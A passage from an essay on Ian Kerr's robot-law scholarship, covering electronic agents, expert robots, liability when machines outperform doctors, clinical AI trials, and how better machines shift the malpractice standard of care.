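# Ian Kerr on robots, delegated decisions and predictive technology

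## Ian Kerr, the Ottawa centre and the book Robot Law

Ian Kerr was a Canadian legal scholar who helped found robot law, the study of how legal rules should apply to robots and artificial intelligence (AI). He held the Canada Research Chair in Ethics, Law and Technology at the University of Ottawa and died in 2019. Much of his work in the field concerns when people should hand decisions over to machines and what happens to legal responsibility once they do. He wrote most of it with others, including a philosopher, a computer scientist and several lawyers.

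### Career and early work

The Canada Research Chairs are a national programme to attract and keep leading academics. The University of Ottawa dates Kerr's first chair, at the junior level (Tier 2), to 2001 and his move to the senior level (Tier 1) to 2009. A later renewal brought $1.5 million for work on the law and policy of robotics and AI. Kerr also had cross-appointments in medicine, philosophy and information studies. The *Press Kit* on iankerr.ca lists The Laws of Robotics among the courses he taught. He belonged to the university's Centre for Law, Technology and Society, whose scholars study the law, ethics and policy of new technologies.

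His interest in machines that act on people's behalf began with software. In *Spirits in a Material World*, Kerr (1999) considered computer programs that negotiate and conclude contracts with no human reviewing the terms. A contract depends on two parties each agreeing to be bound. If a seller's program accepts an order that the seller never saw, it is hard to identify anyone who agreed to that sale. Kerr rejected a proposal to treat such programs as legal persons, able to hold rights and duties as a company can. After examining the solutions adopted by law-reform bodies at the United Nations, in the United States and in Canada, he argued instead for using the law of agency, the rules under which one person's acts can bind another.

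Kerr had taken part in the Canadian drafting. In a recollection on a University of Ottawa page, he describes two debates in the working group. He won the first, over the name "electronic agent", and lost the second, over whether the law should treat these agents as mere instruments or as something more. He thought it would soon be practical to give them an "intermediate ontology", a status between instrument and person. He returned to that position when he began to write about robots.

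### We Robot and the 2016 volume

Michael Froomkin, a law professor at the University of Miami, founded the annual We Robot conference in April 2012. He thought lawyers had come too late to the internet but might still be early for robots. In the University of Miami's *We Robot 2012 Conference arrives at Miami Law* (2012), he described the challenge as starting a conversation "between people who make the robots and those who make the rules". Froomkin's *Media Advisory* (2016) explains the sessions' unusual format. A discussant, rather than the authors, summarises each paper and comments on it. The authors reply briefly, and then the audience, which should have read the paper in advance, takes over the discussion.

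Kerr had two co-written papers on the programme of the first We Robot meeting in 2012, one on expert robots and one on autonomous weapons. Froomkin was the discussant for the paper on expert robots. Both papers became chapters of *Robot Law* (2016), which Kerr edited with Froomkin and Ryan Calo of the University of Washington. The book grew largely out of that meeting. Eight of its fourteen chapters developed from papers listed on the programme, and a ninth came from a project presented there as work in progress.

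*Robot Law*, published by Edward Elgar, has five parts. "Starting points" is about how lawyers should think about robots. The part on responsibility deals with who should pay when a robot injures someone, and whether ordinary accident law is adequate. The part on social and ethical meaning covers how people feel about robots and treat them, including whether the law should protect social robots from violence. The chapters on law enforcement concern machines that detect offences or question suspects. In the last part, on war, Kerr and Katie Szilagyi argue that autonomous weapons can expand what armies regard as necessary.

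### What kind of thing is a robot?

Many of these questions depend on what the law considers a robot to be, and the contributors disagreed about that. In the opening chapter, Neil Richards, a law professor, and William Smart, a roboticist, define a robot as a "non-biological autonomous agent". Herbert Burkert's Jotwell review of their draft, *About Fallacies* (2014), gives the longer version: a constructed system that displays physical and mental agency but is not alive in the biological sense. This definition is mostly compatible with their insistence that robots are tools, because a system can display agency without being an agent. Wendy Grossman's account of the first conference, *A really fancy hammer with a gun* (Open Rights Group), quotes Smart as saying that robots are "always going to be tools", however sophisticated.

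Richards and Smart call the idea that robots are just like people the "Android Fallacy", and their best argument against it concerns blame. The more human a robot looks and seems to behave, the more readily people will credit it with free will, and the less they will hold its designers responsible. Richards and Smart also think that an early choice of metaphor can set the course of the law for decades, and give wiretapping as an example. A judge who thinks of a search as a physical intrusion will not count a tap on an outside wire as one, but a judge who thinks of it as a breach of privacy will. Smart traced the impression that robots have minds of their own to their sensors. A robot can respond to a half-degree change in temperature or a slight change in the light that people nearby don't notice, so its behaviour looks capricious to them.

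Calo (2015), in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw*, starts with an engineering definition of robots as artificial objects or systems that sense the world, process what they sense and act upon the world, each to at least some degree. This excludes a laptop with a camera, which does not act upon the world, and a remote-controlled car with a camera, which relies on a person to do the processing. Calo then identifies three qualities that matter to lawyers: robots usually have bodies, they solve problems in ways nobody anticipated (he calls this emergence), and people respond to them as social beings.

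Calo's case for treating robotics as a distinct area of law rests mainly on the first two. Courts have shielded software makers from most claims over lost data, but they allow claims when faulty software injures someone, so robot makers cannot count on the same protection. The usual tests of fault, such as intention in criminal law, agreement in contract and foreseeability in tort (the law of civil wrongs), are built around people. An engineer who wants a robot to find solutions that no one thought of gives up some ability to foresee what it will do. If it hurts somebody, there may be nobody to blame in the ordinary way. Calo does not think that robots intend anything, and he and Smart agree on this point.

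Jack Balkin, a constitutional scholar, objected to the search for essential qualities. In Balkinization's *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015), he argued that lawyers should not separate the features of a technology from the way people use it, and that people may treat one robot as a person for some purposes and as an object for others. Grossman reports a puzzle from the 2012 meeting that fits Balkin's point. If the police programmed someone's robot butler to ask a question with an incriminating answer, that could resemble either turning a drug dealer into an informer or tampering with property.

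Kerr wrote his own contribution, *Delegation, relinquishment, and responsibility*, with Jason Millar, a philosopher and engineer. It deals with a narrower class of machine, for which unpredictability is "a feature and not a bug". This excludes robots that weld joints or paint cars, because their programmers want no surprises. The main example is Watson, the IBM question-answering system that beat two champions of the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Watson relied on machine learning, in which programmers fit software to data instead of writing out its behaviour rule by rule. Its programmers could not predict its answers, even though they could read every line of its code.

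This class includes software with no body, which the other definitions mostly leave out. Calo says that a technology does not act just by providing information, so a program that only prints a diagnosis is not a robot by his definition. Millar and Kerr would count it as a robot and might call it an expert robot, their term for a machine that has been shown, on strong evidence, to do a well-defined expert task better than the average human expert.

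Millar and Kerr's best reason for giving up the word "tool" is accuracy. They think the word fits Watson badly and will fit its successors worse, because it leaves out both their skill and their capacity to surprise. They do not say that such machines understand anything, or that they rank with human experts as beings. Surprise alone would not be enough for the argument, since a roulette wheel surprises its owner and is still a piece of equipment. The argument needs a machine whose surprising answers are usually right, in work that people used to leave to experts, and Watson was such a machine.

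### A crash without a defect

A hypothetical road accident shows how much the choice matters. Suppose a driverless car with a better safety record than human drivers swerves around a fallen branch and hits a cyclist. Investigators find that the sensors were working and the software ran as its engineers intended, and the passenger had no controls.

If the car is a tool, the cyclist will probably sue its maker under product liability, which usually requires a defect. On these facts the cyclist cannot show one, and the passenger was not careless either, so the cyclist may get nothing. Richards and Smart could reply that the fault lies in the rule rather than in the word "tool", since a legislature could make the maker or the owner pay for every such crash, even without a defect. This is a good reply, and it keeps the cost with the firm that trained the car and judged it ready for the road. But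 Richards and Smart did not work it out themselves. Burkert noticed that their draft did not discuss particular legal problems, and he admired them for considering metaphors first.

Calo's worry about foreseeability applies less to driverless cars than to his own examples, such as a cleaning or delivery robot that injures someone in a completely unexpected way. Tort law does not generally require a defendant to foresee exactly how an accident will happen, and any maker of driverless cars can foresee collisions.

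Millar and Kerr address the difficulty more directly. They argue that product liability works when a tool fails to do what it should, but that with machines of this kind there is "neither defect nor malfunction in the usual sense". For a hospital that relies on a diagnostic machine, they suggest asking what a court would ask about a human expert: whether the decision met the standard of care, the level of skill that the law of negligence requires. For the cyclist, the equivalent question would be whether a competent driver would have braked instead. That gives her a claim to argue, but Millar and Kerr concede that nobody may be able to explain why the car swerved, and that the maker's only defence may be the car's good record.

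A lawyer could challenge the premise by arguing that a car which swerves like this has a defective design. But the court would then have to decide how well a car ought to drive, which is again a question about skill. So Millar and Kerr seem right that judges will end up assessing the machine's decision much as they assess a professional's. Richards and Smart are more convincing on who should pay, because calling the car an expert doesn't identify a defendant and could help one escape liability. Millar and Kerr themselves anticipate the excuse that the robot "was just doing its job".

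### What Kerr asked of lawmakers

On 29 March 2017, Kerr had seven minutes to present these ideas to an open caucus of Canada's Senate Liberals. In speaking notes published by the University of Ottawa, he called Watson "less like a tool, and more like a medical resident". He explained that specialists trained it with pairs of questions and answers and retested it after each update. He also said that Watson diagnosed various cancers correctly 90% of the time, against 50% for doctors. He cited no source for those rates, and a single figure for several cancers is a poor guide to accuracy for any one of them.

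Kerr asked lawmakers to learn quickly to decide when a machine may take over a decision and when people must keep meaningful control. He raised the same question about hospitals, cars and weapons, but his remedies varied widely in detail. He said Canada had no clear policy on machines that select and kill targets without human intervention and had not joined the countries seeking a ban at the United Nations, which he presented as a missed chance for leadership. For health care, he wanted changes in the law, including a regulatory structure for AI, because malpractice rules might otherwise push hospitals into relying on machines. He did not say what a regulator should require. He left driverless cars for the question period.

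### Volume II and the death of the AI author

Calo, Froomkin and Thomasen (2025) edited a sequel, *Robot Law: Volume II*, six years after Kerr's death. Kristen Thomasen, who wrote a chapter of the first book, is an associate member of the Ottawa centre. Kerr co-wrote two of the eleven chapters, one on medical AI and one on authorship. Holohan (2025), reviewing the book in the *European Journal of Risk Regulation*, contrasts the first volume's foundational questions with the second's focus on robots that are already part of society and can in some respects operate without overt human decisions. But the old dispute continues in the new volume. In the opening chapter, Abeba Birhane and Jelle van Dijk argue for discussing human welfare instead of robot rights. Madeleine Clare Elish contributes the idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which a person near the controls takes the blame for a failure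 they could hardly have prevented. In the cyclist's case, that person would be the safety driver, if the car had one.

The chapter on authorship is the hardest to reconcile with Kerr's work on experts. He and Carys Craig, a copyright scholar, presented it at We Robot in April 2019 as *Death of the AI Author*. Other scholars had been asking whether programs that generate text or music with growing independence should change what the law means by an author. Craig and Kerr answer that progress in AI has no bearing on the question. They consider calling a machine an author a category mistake, like asking what colour the number seven is.

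Craig and Kerr (2021), in *The Death of the AI Author*, base this on an account of authorship as a dialogue with other people, the point of which is to cultivate selves and social relations. A machine that produces a fine poem is therefore no closer to being an author. This claim goes further than the usual legal objection, which is that a generative program cannot own copyright because it has no legal personhood. Annemarie Bridy, whom Calo quotes, made that objection but still called the program the "author-in-fact". A legislature could remove Bridy's obstacle by statute, but Craig and Kerr deny that the program is an author in fact.

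Kerr thus held that a machine may be an expert, at least in a weak sense, but can never be an author. The two positions are consistent if expertise and authorship are judged by different standards. Millar and Kerr judge expertise by results, and a patient who wants the right diagnosis has reason to care about results, whoever or whatever supplies them. Craig and Kerr define authorship by the relation between people, so no result could make a machine an author.

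But expertise can be defined socially too. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans, on whom Millar and Kerr draw, hold that people become experts by joining a community of experts and learning to talk with its members. Millar and Kerr drop that requirement for robots and ask only for performance. Someone who wanted machine authors could likewise define an "author" weakly, as whatever reliably produces works that readers value. To block this, Kerr would have to explain why performance is enough in medicine but not in literature. A fair answer is that people consult a doctor chiefly to get well, whereas on Craig and Kerr's account the exchange between author and reader is itself the point. But this answer weakens the case for the expert robot, because some of a doctor's work, such as talking a frightened patient through a choice, is also an exchange between people. Machines could then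 be experts at diagnosis but not at medicine as a whole.

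## Expert robots and the argument for delegating decisions to them

In their chapter on expert robots, Millar and Kerr argue that if a society builds machines that outperform its experts, it will struggle to justify keeping the experts in charge. They ask when people may relinquish control of an expert task, that is, let the machine's decision stand without a human review that could change it. They also ask who is responsible when a machine and a human expert disagree and the result is bad.

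### From unpredictable software to expertise

Watson was unpredictable partly because it searched a body of text that could in principle include the whole internet, which millions of people are always changing. It also learned over time how to make sense of what it found. Millar and Kerr therefore say that the code "underdetermines" the behaviour, meaning that someone who knew every rule in the program could not explain from the rules alone why Watson won.

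Millar and Kerr see a likeness between Watson and human experts. The sociologist Harry Collins studied scientists who tried to repeat one another's experiments, and found that published methods and even laboratory notes were usually not enough. The scientists had to work beside someone who had already done the experiment. This gave them tacit knowledge, the things people know how to do without being able to state the rules. Collins and Robert Evans hold that this knowledge separates experts from novices. Millar and Kerr suggest that Watson had a weak form of it. Human experts even mentored Watson in a sense, by marking its answers right or wrong so that the learning software could adjust.

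The comparison is suggestive, but if a program's rules do not fully explain its success, it does not follow that knowledge explains the rest. The later argument depends little on this comparison, because the definition of an expert robot requires only strong evidence that it gets better results than the average human expert. A driverless car would qualify if its safety record beat the average driver's by a margin that experts had agreed on in advance.

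### The argument and its four cases

The main argument starts from evidence-based practice, the standard in medicine and several other fields. A pharmacist recommends acetaminophen for a high fever because the evidence favours it, and one who chose a less effective drug would have to explain why. Millar and Kerr call this pressure the normative pull of evidence. They apply it to the choice of who decides, as well as to the choice of treatment. Their reasoning has four steps:

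1. Experts ought to do whatever the best available evidence shows is most likely to give a good result.
2. An expert robot is, by definition, right more often at its task than the average human expert.
3. In an urgent disagreement, nobody has time to work out whose reasons are better, so the robot's record is the only guide.
4. The robot should therefore decide, and a human who overrides it and turns out to be right has been lucky.

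Millar and Kerr test this on cases where a robot and a human expert work side by side, which they call co-robotics. If both make the same recommendation and it turns out well, there is nothing to dispute. If it turns out badly, the human looks at least as blameworthy as the robot.

Cases where the robot and the doctor disagree are harder. Suppose the robot's diagnosis is right and the doctor's is wrong. If the robot's decision stands, the patient gets the right treatment, and the doctor can justify trusting the robot by its record. If the doctor's decision stands and the patient dies, the hospital has to explain why it preferred the expert with the worse record.

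A doctor who disagrees with a robot may turn out to be right. Millar and Kerr accept that people may resent a machine's mistake more than a human one, but they deny that this justifies giving humans the final decision. Before the outcome is known, no one can tell whether a disagreement is one where the doctor is right or one where the robot is. A successful override is therefore a case of moral luck, a term from the philosophers Thomas Nagel and Bernard Williams for situations where praise or blame depends on something outside a person's control.

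A doctor might reply that the machine is sometimes clearly wrong, as Watson was when it answered "Toronto" to a *Jeopardy!* clue about a US city. Millar and Kerr respond that experts who disagree usually each think the evidence clearly supports them, so a feeling of clarity cannot settle who should decide.

### When does overriding pay?

Near the end of the chapter, Millar and Kerr imagine a robot that is right in nine cases out of ten and a human who is right in seven. These figures allow a test of the claim about luck. If the errors are independent, so that a case which defeats the robot is no harder than usual for the human, 100 cases divide like this:

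| | Human right | Human wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot right** | 63 | 27 |
| **Robot wrong** | 7 | 3 |

Letting the robot decide every case gives 90 good results. A doctor who overrides it at every disagreement gains 7 cases and loses 27, which brings the total down to 70. If the doctor instead overrides selectively, in a share *c* of the 7 cases where only the doctor is right and a share *w* of the 27 where only the robot is right, the net gain is 7*c* − 27*w*. Overriding improves the total only if *c* is more than 27/7 (about 3.9) times *w*.

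That is difficult but possible. A doctor who caught five of the seven and wrongly overrode three of the 27 would raise the total to 92. She could expect to do about as well in the next hundred cases, so the improvement would not be just luck. The fourth step therefore does not follow from the robot's better record alone. It also requires a strong form of the third step, that the doctor has no useful sense of when the robot is failing.

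The threshold also depends on the independence assumption. Some cases are hard for everyone, and if the doctor were right in only two of the robot's ten failures, the threshold would rise to 11. If the robot failed only where the doctor succeeded, the threshold would fall to 3, the lowest possible with these success rates.

### Doctors, machines and both together

Studies of medical diagnosis bear on whether doctors have that sense, although most measure the team's accuracy and do not count overrides. In a 2024 trial, Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases and let some of them use the language model GPT-4 alongside their usual references. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) gives the median scores as 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors had an hour for up to six cases, according to *Perspectives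 on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* (2026), so this was not an emergency. Millar and Kerr had expected disagreements to cause few problems when experts had time to compare reasons.

The trial does not show that doctors rejected good advice, however, because they had to question the chatbot themselves, and some may never have got the right diagnosis from it. Poor copying of the case into the chatbot is probably not the whole explanation. *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots* examined chat logs from two trials and found that no way of entering a case, from short queries to pasting in the whole text, was associated with higher scores.

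A different arrangement worked better in *From Tool to Teammate* (2025), a randomised trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI assessed each case independently, and the AI then summarised where they agreed and differed. Clinicians averaged 85% when the AI gave its opinion first and 82% when it went second, against 75% with traditional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either team's score. Clinicians clearly did better with the AI, but there is no sign that the teams did better than the AI alone. The scores of 90% and 75% are also close to the chapter's hypothetical nine and seven, and if errors are independent, they put the threshold for overriding at 3.

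The gap can be much wider on difficult cases. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), a Microsoft team used 304 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, in which the diagnostician had to ask questions and order tests step by step. Microsoft's system, running on OpenAI's o3 model, was 80% accurate, or 85.5% when set for maximum accuracy, while generalist physicians averaged 20%. In *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, Revell (2026) reports a smaller lead, with the tool more than twice as accurate as general physicians. These cases are unusually hard, so generalists' scores on them are a poor guide to how they perform on an ordinary day in a clinic.

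By August 2026 some doctors were applying Millar and Kerr's argument to existing AI systems. The oncologist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors argued in *JAMA* that AI alone is likely to do better than physicians, whether or not they use AI, at cognitive tasks such as diagnosis and prescribing. Their essay, which appears on Khosla Ventures' page *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, also claims that humans who stay in the loop to correct AI errors will probably make the AI perform worse. Two co-authors have a commercial interest in the answer. EMARKETER's *Doctors and AI advocates clash over who should make clinical decisions* identifies Vinod Khosla as a venture capitalist and Neal Khosla as the chief executive of a health technology company. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, replied in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age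 of AI* (2026) that physicians "have to be in the loop".

The physician Robert Wachter accepts that doctors "may sometimes get in the way" when the AI has a well-prepared set of facts, but thinks the essay leaves out much of what they do beyond diagnosing and choosing treatments. Emanuel and Abe Baker-Butler, in a reply that Wachter (2026) published in *Straw Men and Doormen, Revisited*, cite Zeltzer's study of 461 real visits, in which an AI questioned patients online and recommended treatment before physicians saw them. The physicians had access to the AI's advice, but their recommendations were worse than the AI's.

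This is better evidence than written cases, but having access to the advice does not prove that the physicians read it. Sensible Medicine's *Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Medicine* adds that the visits were for simple complaints in virtual urgent care, and that the AI's confidence was too low to make a recommendation in 21% of cases. The study therefore supports delegating decisions when the AI's confidence is high enough, with a doctor still needed for the rest.

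### What happened when clinicians ignored the machine

The most direct evidence on overriding machine advice comes from Kenya. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who hold a three-year diploma, to work with or without a system built on GPT-4o. The system analysed their notes and raised a red alert when it classified something as wrong or harmful. An expert panel reviewed 1,000 of these alerts and rated about 92% of the advice as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232.

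The panel judged that the officers were justified in their decisions to follow or depart from the advice in only 284 cases. Even if all 195 cases of full compliance were unjustified, at least 521 of the 805 full or partial departures were too, or about 65%. In the worked example, overriding improves results only if more than half of the overrides that change the result are correct. These officers seem not to have met that standard.

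The comparison is rough because a partial departure is not quite an override, and the panel judged decisions rather than their effects on patients. Those effects were much less striking, with treatment failing within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds of failure were lower with the AI, but this could also have been due to chance. An earlier study of nearly 40,000 visits in the same clinics, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom and colleagues, 2025), found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors with the AI.

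In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji takes the Kenyan trial as a warning that better performance on measurable steps need not mean better care. This matters for Millar and Kerr's argument because its first premise is about results. But the trial cannot settle whether the AI should decide, because the AI did not decide alone for any group of patients, and clinicians often ignored it. The trial also used a model that newer ones now outperform.

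These studies support the claim about luck as a generalisation about present clinicians, but they do not show that it holds for overriding in general. Clinicians appear to be poor at telling when the machine is wrong, but none of these trials trained them to do it or allowed only those with a good record of overrides to override.

### Objections to the expert robot

One objection is that experts must be able to explain themselves. Millar and Kerr reply that explaining is one way of showing expertise, not the test of it. They add that Watson could explain itself a little, since it displayed its three best answers with its confidence in each, and answered only when its confidence passed a set threshold. Their reply is fair about what makes someone an expert, but explanations also help colleagues catch mistakes. In the worked example, a good explanation could raise *c* without raising *w*.

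In a radiology experiment, *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), the format of a model's advice made a large difference overall to doctors' accuracy. Doctors who saw the model's standard output or a list of possible diagnoses were not significantly more accurate than doctors with no AI advice. A hospital that wants to keep doctors in control therefore has reason to test how its machine explains its advice.

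A more serious objection is that averages can hide groups of patients whom the machine serves worse. Suppose the machine is right for 95% of patients in a large group and 70% in a small group that makes up a fifth of the total, for an average of 90%. Doctors might be right for 68% of the large group and 78% of the small one, for an average of 70%. These averages match the chapter's figures, but a doctor who overrides the machine for patients in the small group is now following the evidence. The risk is realistic because language models, as Agweyu and colleagues note, learn mostly from data produced by rich countries' health systems and may be poorly calibrated for clinics elsewhere.

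Millar and Kerr could answer that the robot is an expert only at a well-defined task, so a hospital should define the task as diagnosing the large group. Their account of evidence-based medicine, which they take from David Sackett and colleagues, supports this answer because it concerns "the care of individual patients". This answer preserves the argument but narrows it. Somebody has to check the machine's record for each group before anyone relinquishes control, and good records are hardest to collect for small groups. Doctors also vary, and an expert robot has to beat only the average expert, so its record does not show that it should overrule an outstanding one.

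The task also needs to be defined carefully, because machines are better at some parts of medicine than others. The Conversation's *AI is now very good at diagnosing health problems* (2026) reports that doctors are still better at weighing treatment options, though Emanuel and his co-authors count prescribing among the tasks where AI already rivals doctors.

Watson is an awkward example of an expert robot. Its quiz show win is strong evidence of expertise at quizzes, but Millar and Kerr did not show that it was an expert in cancer care by their own definition. They describe how IBM had installed it at several American health organisations for testing. At the Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center and the New York Genome Center, it used genetic information about patients and their tumours to help doctors choose drugs. Millar and Kerr's sources for this are IBM's announcements and press reports,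 and they cite no comparison of how patients fared with and without Watson.

One possible reply is that Watson only illustrates a conditional argument, and that better-tested systems have since replaced it. But people may be swayed by claims about a system's performance before there is evidence for them, as when Kerr gave the Senate Liberals unsourced figures for Watson's accuracy in 2017.

### A good record and no reasons

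Millar and Kerr admit that their argument ends in a paradox. Evidence justifies handing the decision to the robot, but when a patient is harmed, there may be no evidence that explains the robot's decision. They add in a footnote that if nobody understands how the machine works, it is hard to see its decisions as evidence-based, since the only evidence is its success.

The two authors write that one of them, whom they don't name, is "deeply sympathetic" to doctors who trust human intuition over the machine, like Gregory House in the television series. They concede that this sympathy is little help in deciding liability if the robot gets nine cases right and the human seven. They also don't want a law requiring every expert robot to explain its decisions, because it might keep humans in control but sacrifice much of the good the robots could do.

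The paradox has a parallel in ordinary medicine, where doctors prescribe drugs based on trials and can defend a prescription without knowing why the drug failed in one patient. But when a robot makes the diagnosis, the patient loses the chance to challenge the reasons for it. A human expert can give those reasons, and another expert can testify in court that they were bad. How malpractice law might respond and whether doctors might lose their skills are separate questions.

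Philosophers call the wider problem a "responsibility gap", in which a machine causes harm and no one is responsible. Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, traces the idea to Andreas Matthias, who thought society must either accept such gaps or give up machines that learn. Others think responsibility can still be traced to the people who design or supervise the machines. Daniel Tigard denies that there is a gap. He argues that if neither the machine nor any human is a fitting target for blame, it is a mistake to demand someone to blame.

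Danaher, by contrast, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. He focuses on tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and every option leaves something to regret. A doctor who can save only one of two patients, aged 50 and 80, faces such a choice. People may pretend that the choice is not tragic, pass it to someone else, or make it and live with the consequences. Passing it to another person only moves the burden, but passing it to a machine could relieve everyone of part of it, if people accept that some of the responsibility disappears. Danaher claims only that delegating to machines is sometimes worthwhile, and he says that some machines would make the burden heavier.

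This helps Millar and Kerr with triage more than with diagnosis. A missed cancer is usually a factual error, and nobody had to sacrifice one patient for another. The family may also care less about blame than about money for the patient's care. Danaher cites a European Commission report that distinguishes a culpability gap, where there is no one to blame, from a compensation gap, where there is no one to pay. A society could accept the culpability gap and close the compensation gap by making hospitals pay.

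Millar and Kerr do not choose between such schemes, and say that they have "barely scratched the surface" of liability. They also leave open how people could keep some control alongside machines that make decisions, why that might be good, and how to ensure that the machines are reliable once people have given up control.

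## How better machines change legal standards in medicine and war

Some legal rules set a fixed limit, such as a speed limit. Others require an act to be reasonable or necessary, which depends partly on the tools available at the time. Better tools can therefore change what these rules require or permit, even if no legislature amends them. Kerr and his co-authors described this effect in medicine, where they expected better machines to push doctors into relying on them, and in war, where they feared that autonomous weapons would let armies treat more violence as necessary.

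### How a machine becomes the standard of care

*When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019), by Froomkin, Kerr and Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University, takes up the malpractice question. It assumes that a machine-learning system will one day be measurably better than doctors at some diagnostic task. The system might, for example, miss fewer diseases without raising more false alarms, or raise fewer false alarms without missing more diseases.

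American malpractice law compares a doctor with a reasonably competent colleague, and what counts as competent changes with technology. The classic case concerns the *T.J. Hooper*, one of two tugboats that lost coal barges in a storm off New Jersey in 1928. It had no working radio to pick up storm warnings. Coastal carriers did not generally carry radios, but Judge Learned Hand held that going without one was negligent, because a suitable set was cheap and a whole trade can be slow to adopt new technology.

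Lawyers summarise a later opinion by Hand as B < PL. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if its burden (B) is less than the probability of the harm it would prevent (P) times the size of the loss (L). Suppose a machine costs $20 a scan to use and, in every 1,000 scans, catches one cancer that the radiologist would have missed. If a missed cancer does $500,000 of harm, the expected gain is $500 a scan, and a hospital that goes without the machine is negligent. If the machine caught only one extra cancer per 50,000 scans, the expected gain would be $10 a scan, and the hospital could reasonably decline it.

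American courts long did not apply this test to doctors and asked only whether they had followed the custom of their profession, often in their own locality. By 2009 almost half the states had adopted a test of reasonable care instead. Even before then, courts sometimes changed what they expected of doctors quickly. In 1910 a Washington court heard that doctors used x-rays only "as a matter of extreme care", and it declined to treat omitting one as clear negligence. By 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to x-ray an injured eye could establish a case.

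Courts can also move too soon. Early studies suggested that electronic fetal monitoring would halve deaths during labour and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined those predictions, but the related malpractice verdicts continued.

Froomkin and colleagues expect diagnostic software to spread more easily than most medical inventions, because a hospital can send its scans to a computer elsewhere. Once the software is the standard of care, relying on it protects a doctor, while overriding it exposes her to "a terrible malpractice risk". But a doctor who accepts a plainly ludicrous diagnosis would still be negligent.

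Cost has the same effect. At first the hospital pays for both the machine and the doctors who check it. To save money, it gives each doctor more cases to check, so the checks become less careful while the doctor's liability stays the same. Eventually hospitals and insurers may drop the checks altogether. Medical students would then avoid the specialty, although early evidence was mixed. A survey at 17 Canadian medical schools found that fear of AI discouraged many students from choosing radiology, but in 2017–18 American diagnostic radiology programmes drew their highest percentage of applicants since 2010.

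### What a mechanised specialty stops learning

Froomkin and colleagues call the result a diagnostic monoculture, in which medicine and law have settled on one mechanised way of making diagnoses in a specialty. They worry mainly about where new training data would come from, since diagnostic systems usually learn from cases that experts have labelled. If someone invents a sharper scanner, a radiologist can probably read the new images straight away, but the software needs a new set of labelled images, and by then there may be few radiologists left to label them.

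The old system can sometimes label images for the new one, if each patient undergoes both kinds of imaging. This is harmless with photographs of skin, but it would expose many patients to extra radiation with CT scans.

The difficulty grows if machines choose treatments as well. If a system always recommends one drug regimen for a type of cancer, doctors get no new results on radiation and cannot learn whether it would work better for some patients. Suppose the drugs help 60% of a group and radiation would help 70%. The records would show 60% every year, and nothing in them would look like a mistake. Froomkin and colleagues say that nobody could be confident such a system was still improving, though they do not claim that it must get worse.

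They concede that doctors treating deadly cancers face a similar problem, because it would be wrong to leave a control group untreated. But oncologists run trials that compare two treatments when they do not know which is better. A trial could compare drugs with radiation while the diagnostic machine stays in use, so the loop is not inevitable. An expert would still have to suspect that radiation might be better and design the trial, and hospitals might no longer employ such experts.

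### Four remedies

Froomkin and colleagues consider a long list of remedies, including a revival of the locality rule and a requirement that several competing systems examine each case. Four of their proposals bear most directly on the role of doctors:

| Remedy | What would change | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| **Broad exception** | Going without the machine would not be malpractice | Cost would still push doctors out, and some patients would lose a more accurate diagnosis |
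| **Narrow exception** | Doctors would have to consult the machine but could overrule it unless grossly negligent | Doctors might overrule too many correct diagnoses |
| **Tax for an expert corps** | A tax on the machines would pay radiologists to monitor them, label new data and do research | No market signal would show how many experts to employ |
| **Machine plus human review** | The standard of care would require the machine and a doctor's meaningful review | Someone would have to pay for both |

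They choose the last. A doctor who overruled the machine would have to justify the decision on the facts of the case, as doctors do now. She would therefore have more reason to be careful than under the narrow exception. But a patient could not win just by showing that the doctor had departed from the machine's diagnosis. The rule would also stop hospitals from saving money by dropping the review.

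Requiring human review would lose the savings that machines would otherwise bring, and some patients might be unable to afford the combined service. Froomkin and colleagues leave courts to decide what counts as "meaningful" review. They admit that their solution has a "whiff of the Luddite" and may not be permanent.

It is also unclear whether review would produce enough new data, because that depends on how often the machine fails and how many of its failures doctors catch. If it fails in ten cases in 100 and doctors catch half of them, 1,000 reviews yield 50 useful corrections. If it fails in only one case in 100 and doctors still catch half, 1,000 reviews yield five, so each correction takes ten times as many reviews. Universal review therefore becomes harder to defend as the machine improves, and a small corps of experts starts to look like better value.

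### The single patient and the system

In 2016 Millar and Kerr argued that evidence favours letting the better machine decide, at least in an urgent disagreement. Three years later Kerr wanted a doctor meaningfully involved in every diagnosis. The positions are compatible because the earlier argument concerns one patient, who does best with whichever expert is right more often, while the later one concerns all patients over decades. Diagnosing patients also gives doctors the judgement needed to label training data. This benefits future patients, but no one pays doctors for it. A hospital that replaces its doctors with machines may serve each of today's patients well but leave medicine less able to improve.

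These interests can conflict, however. If the machine does better alone than with a doctor, some patients will suffer when doctors mistakenly override it, so that later patients can benefit. Froomkin and colleagues recognise that the law must balance these interests, but do not say how many mistaken overrides would be too many.

They say private firms could ask staff doctors to shadow the machines and compare diagnoses. A hospital could reduce the conflict by doing the same in a sample of cases and letting the machine's decision stand unless the doctor found an obvious error. This would keep doctors in practice and reveal disagreements at little risk to patients, but it would also give up much of the human control that Kerr wanted.

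### Can doctors drop out of the loop?

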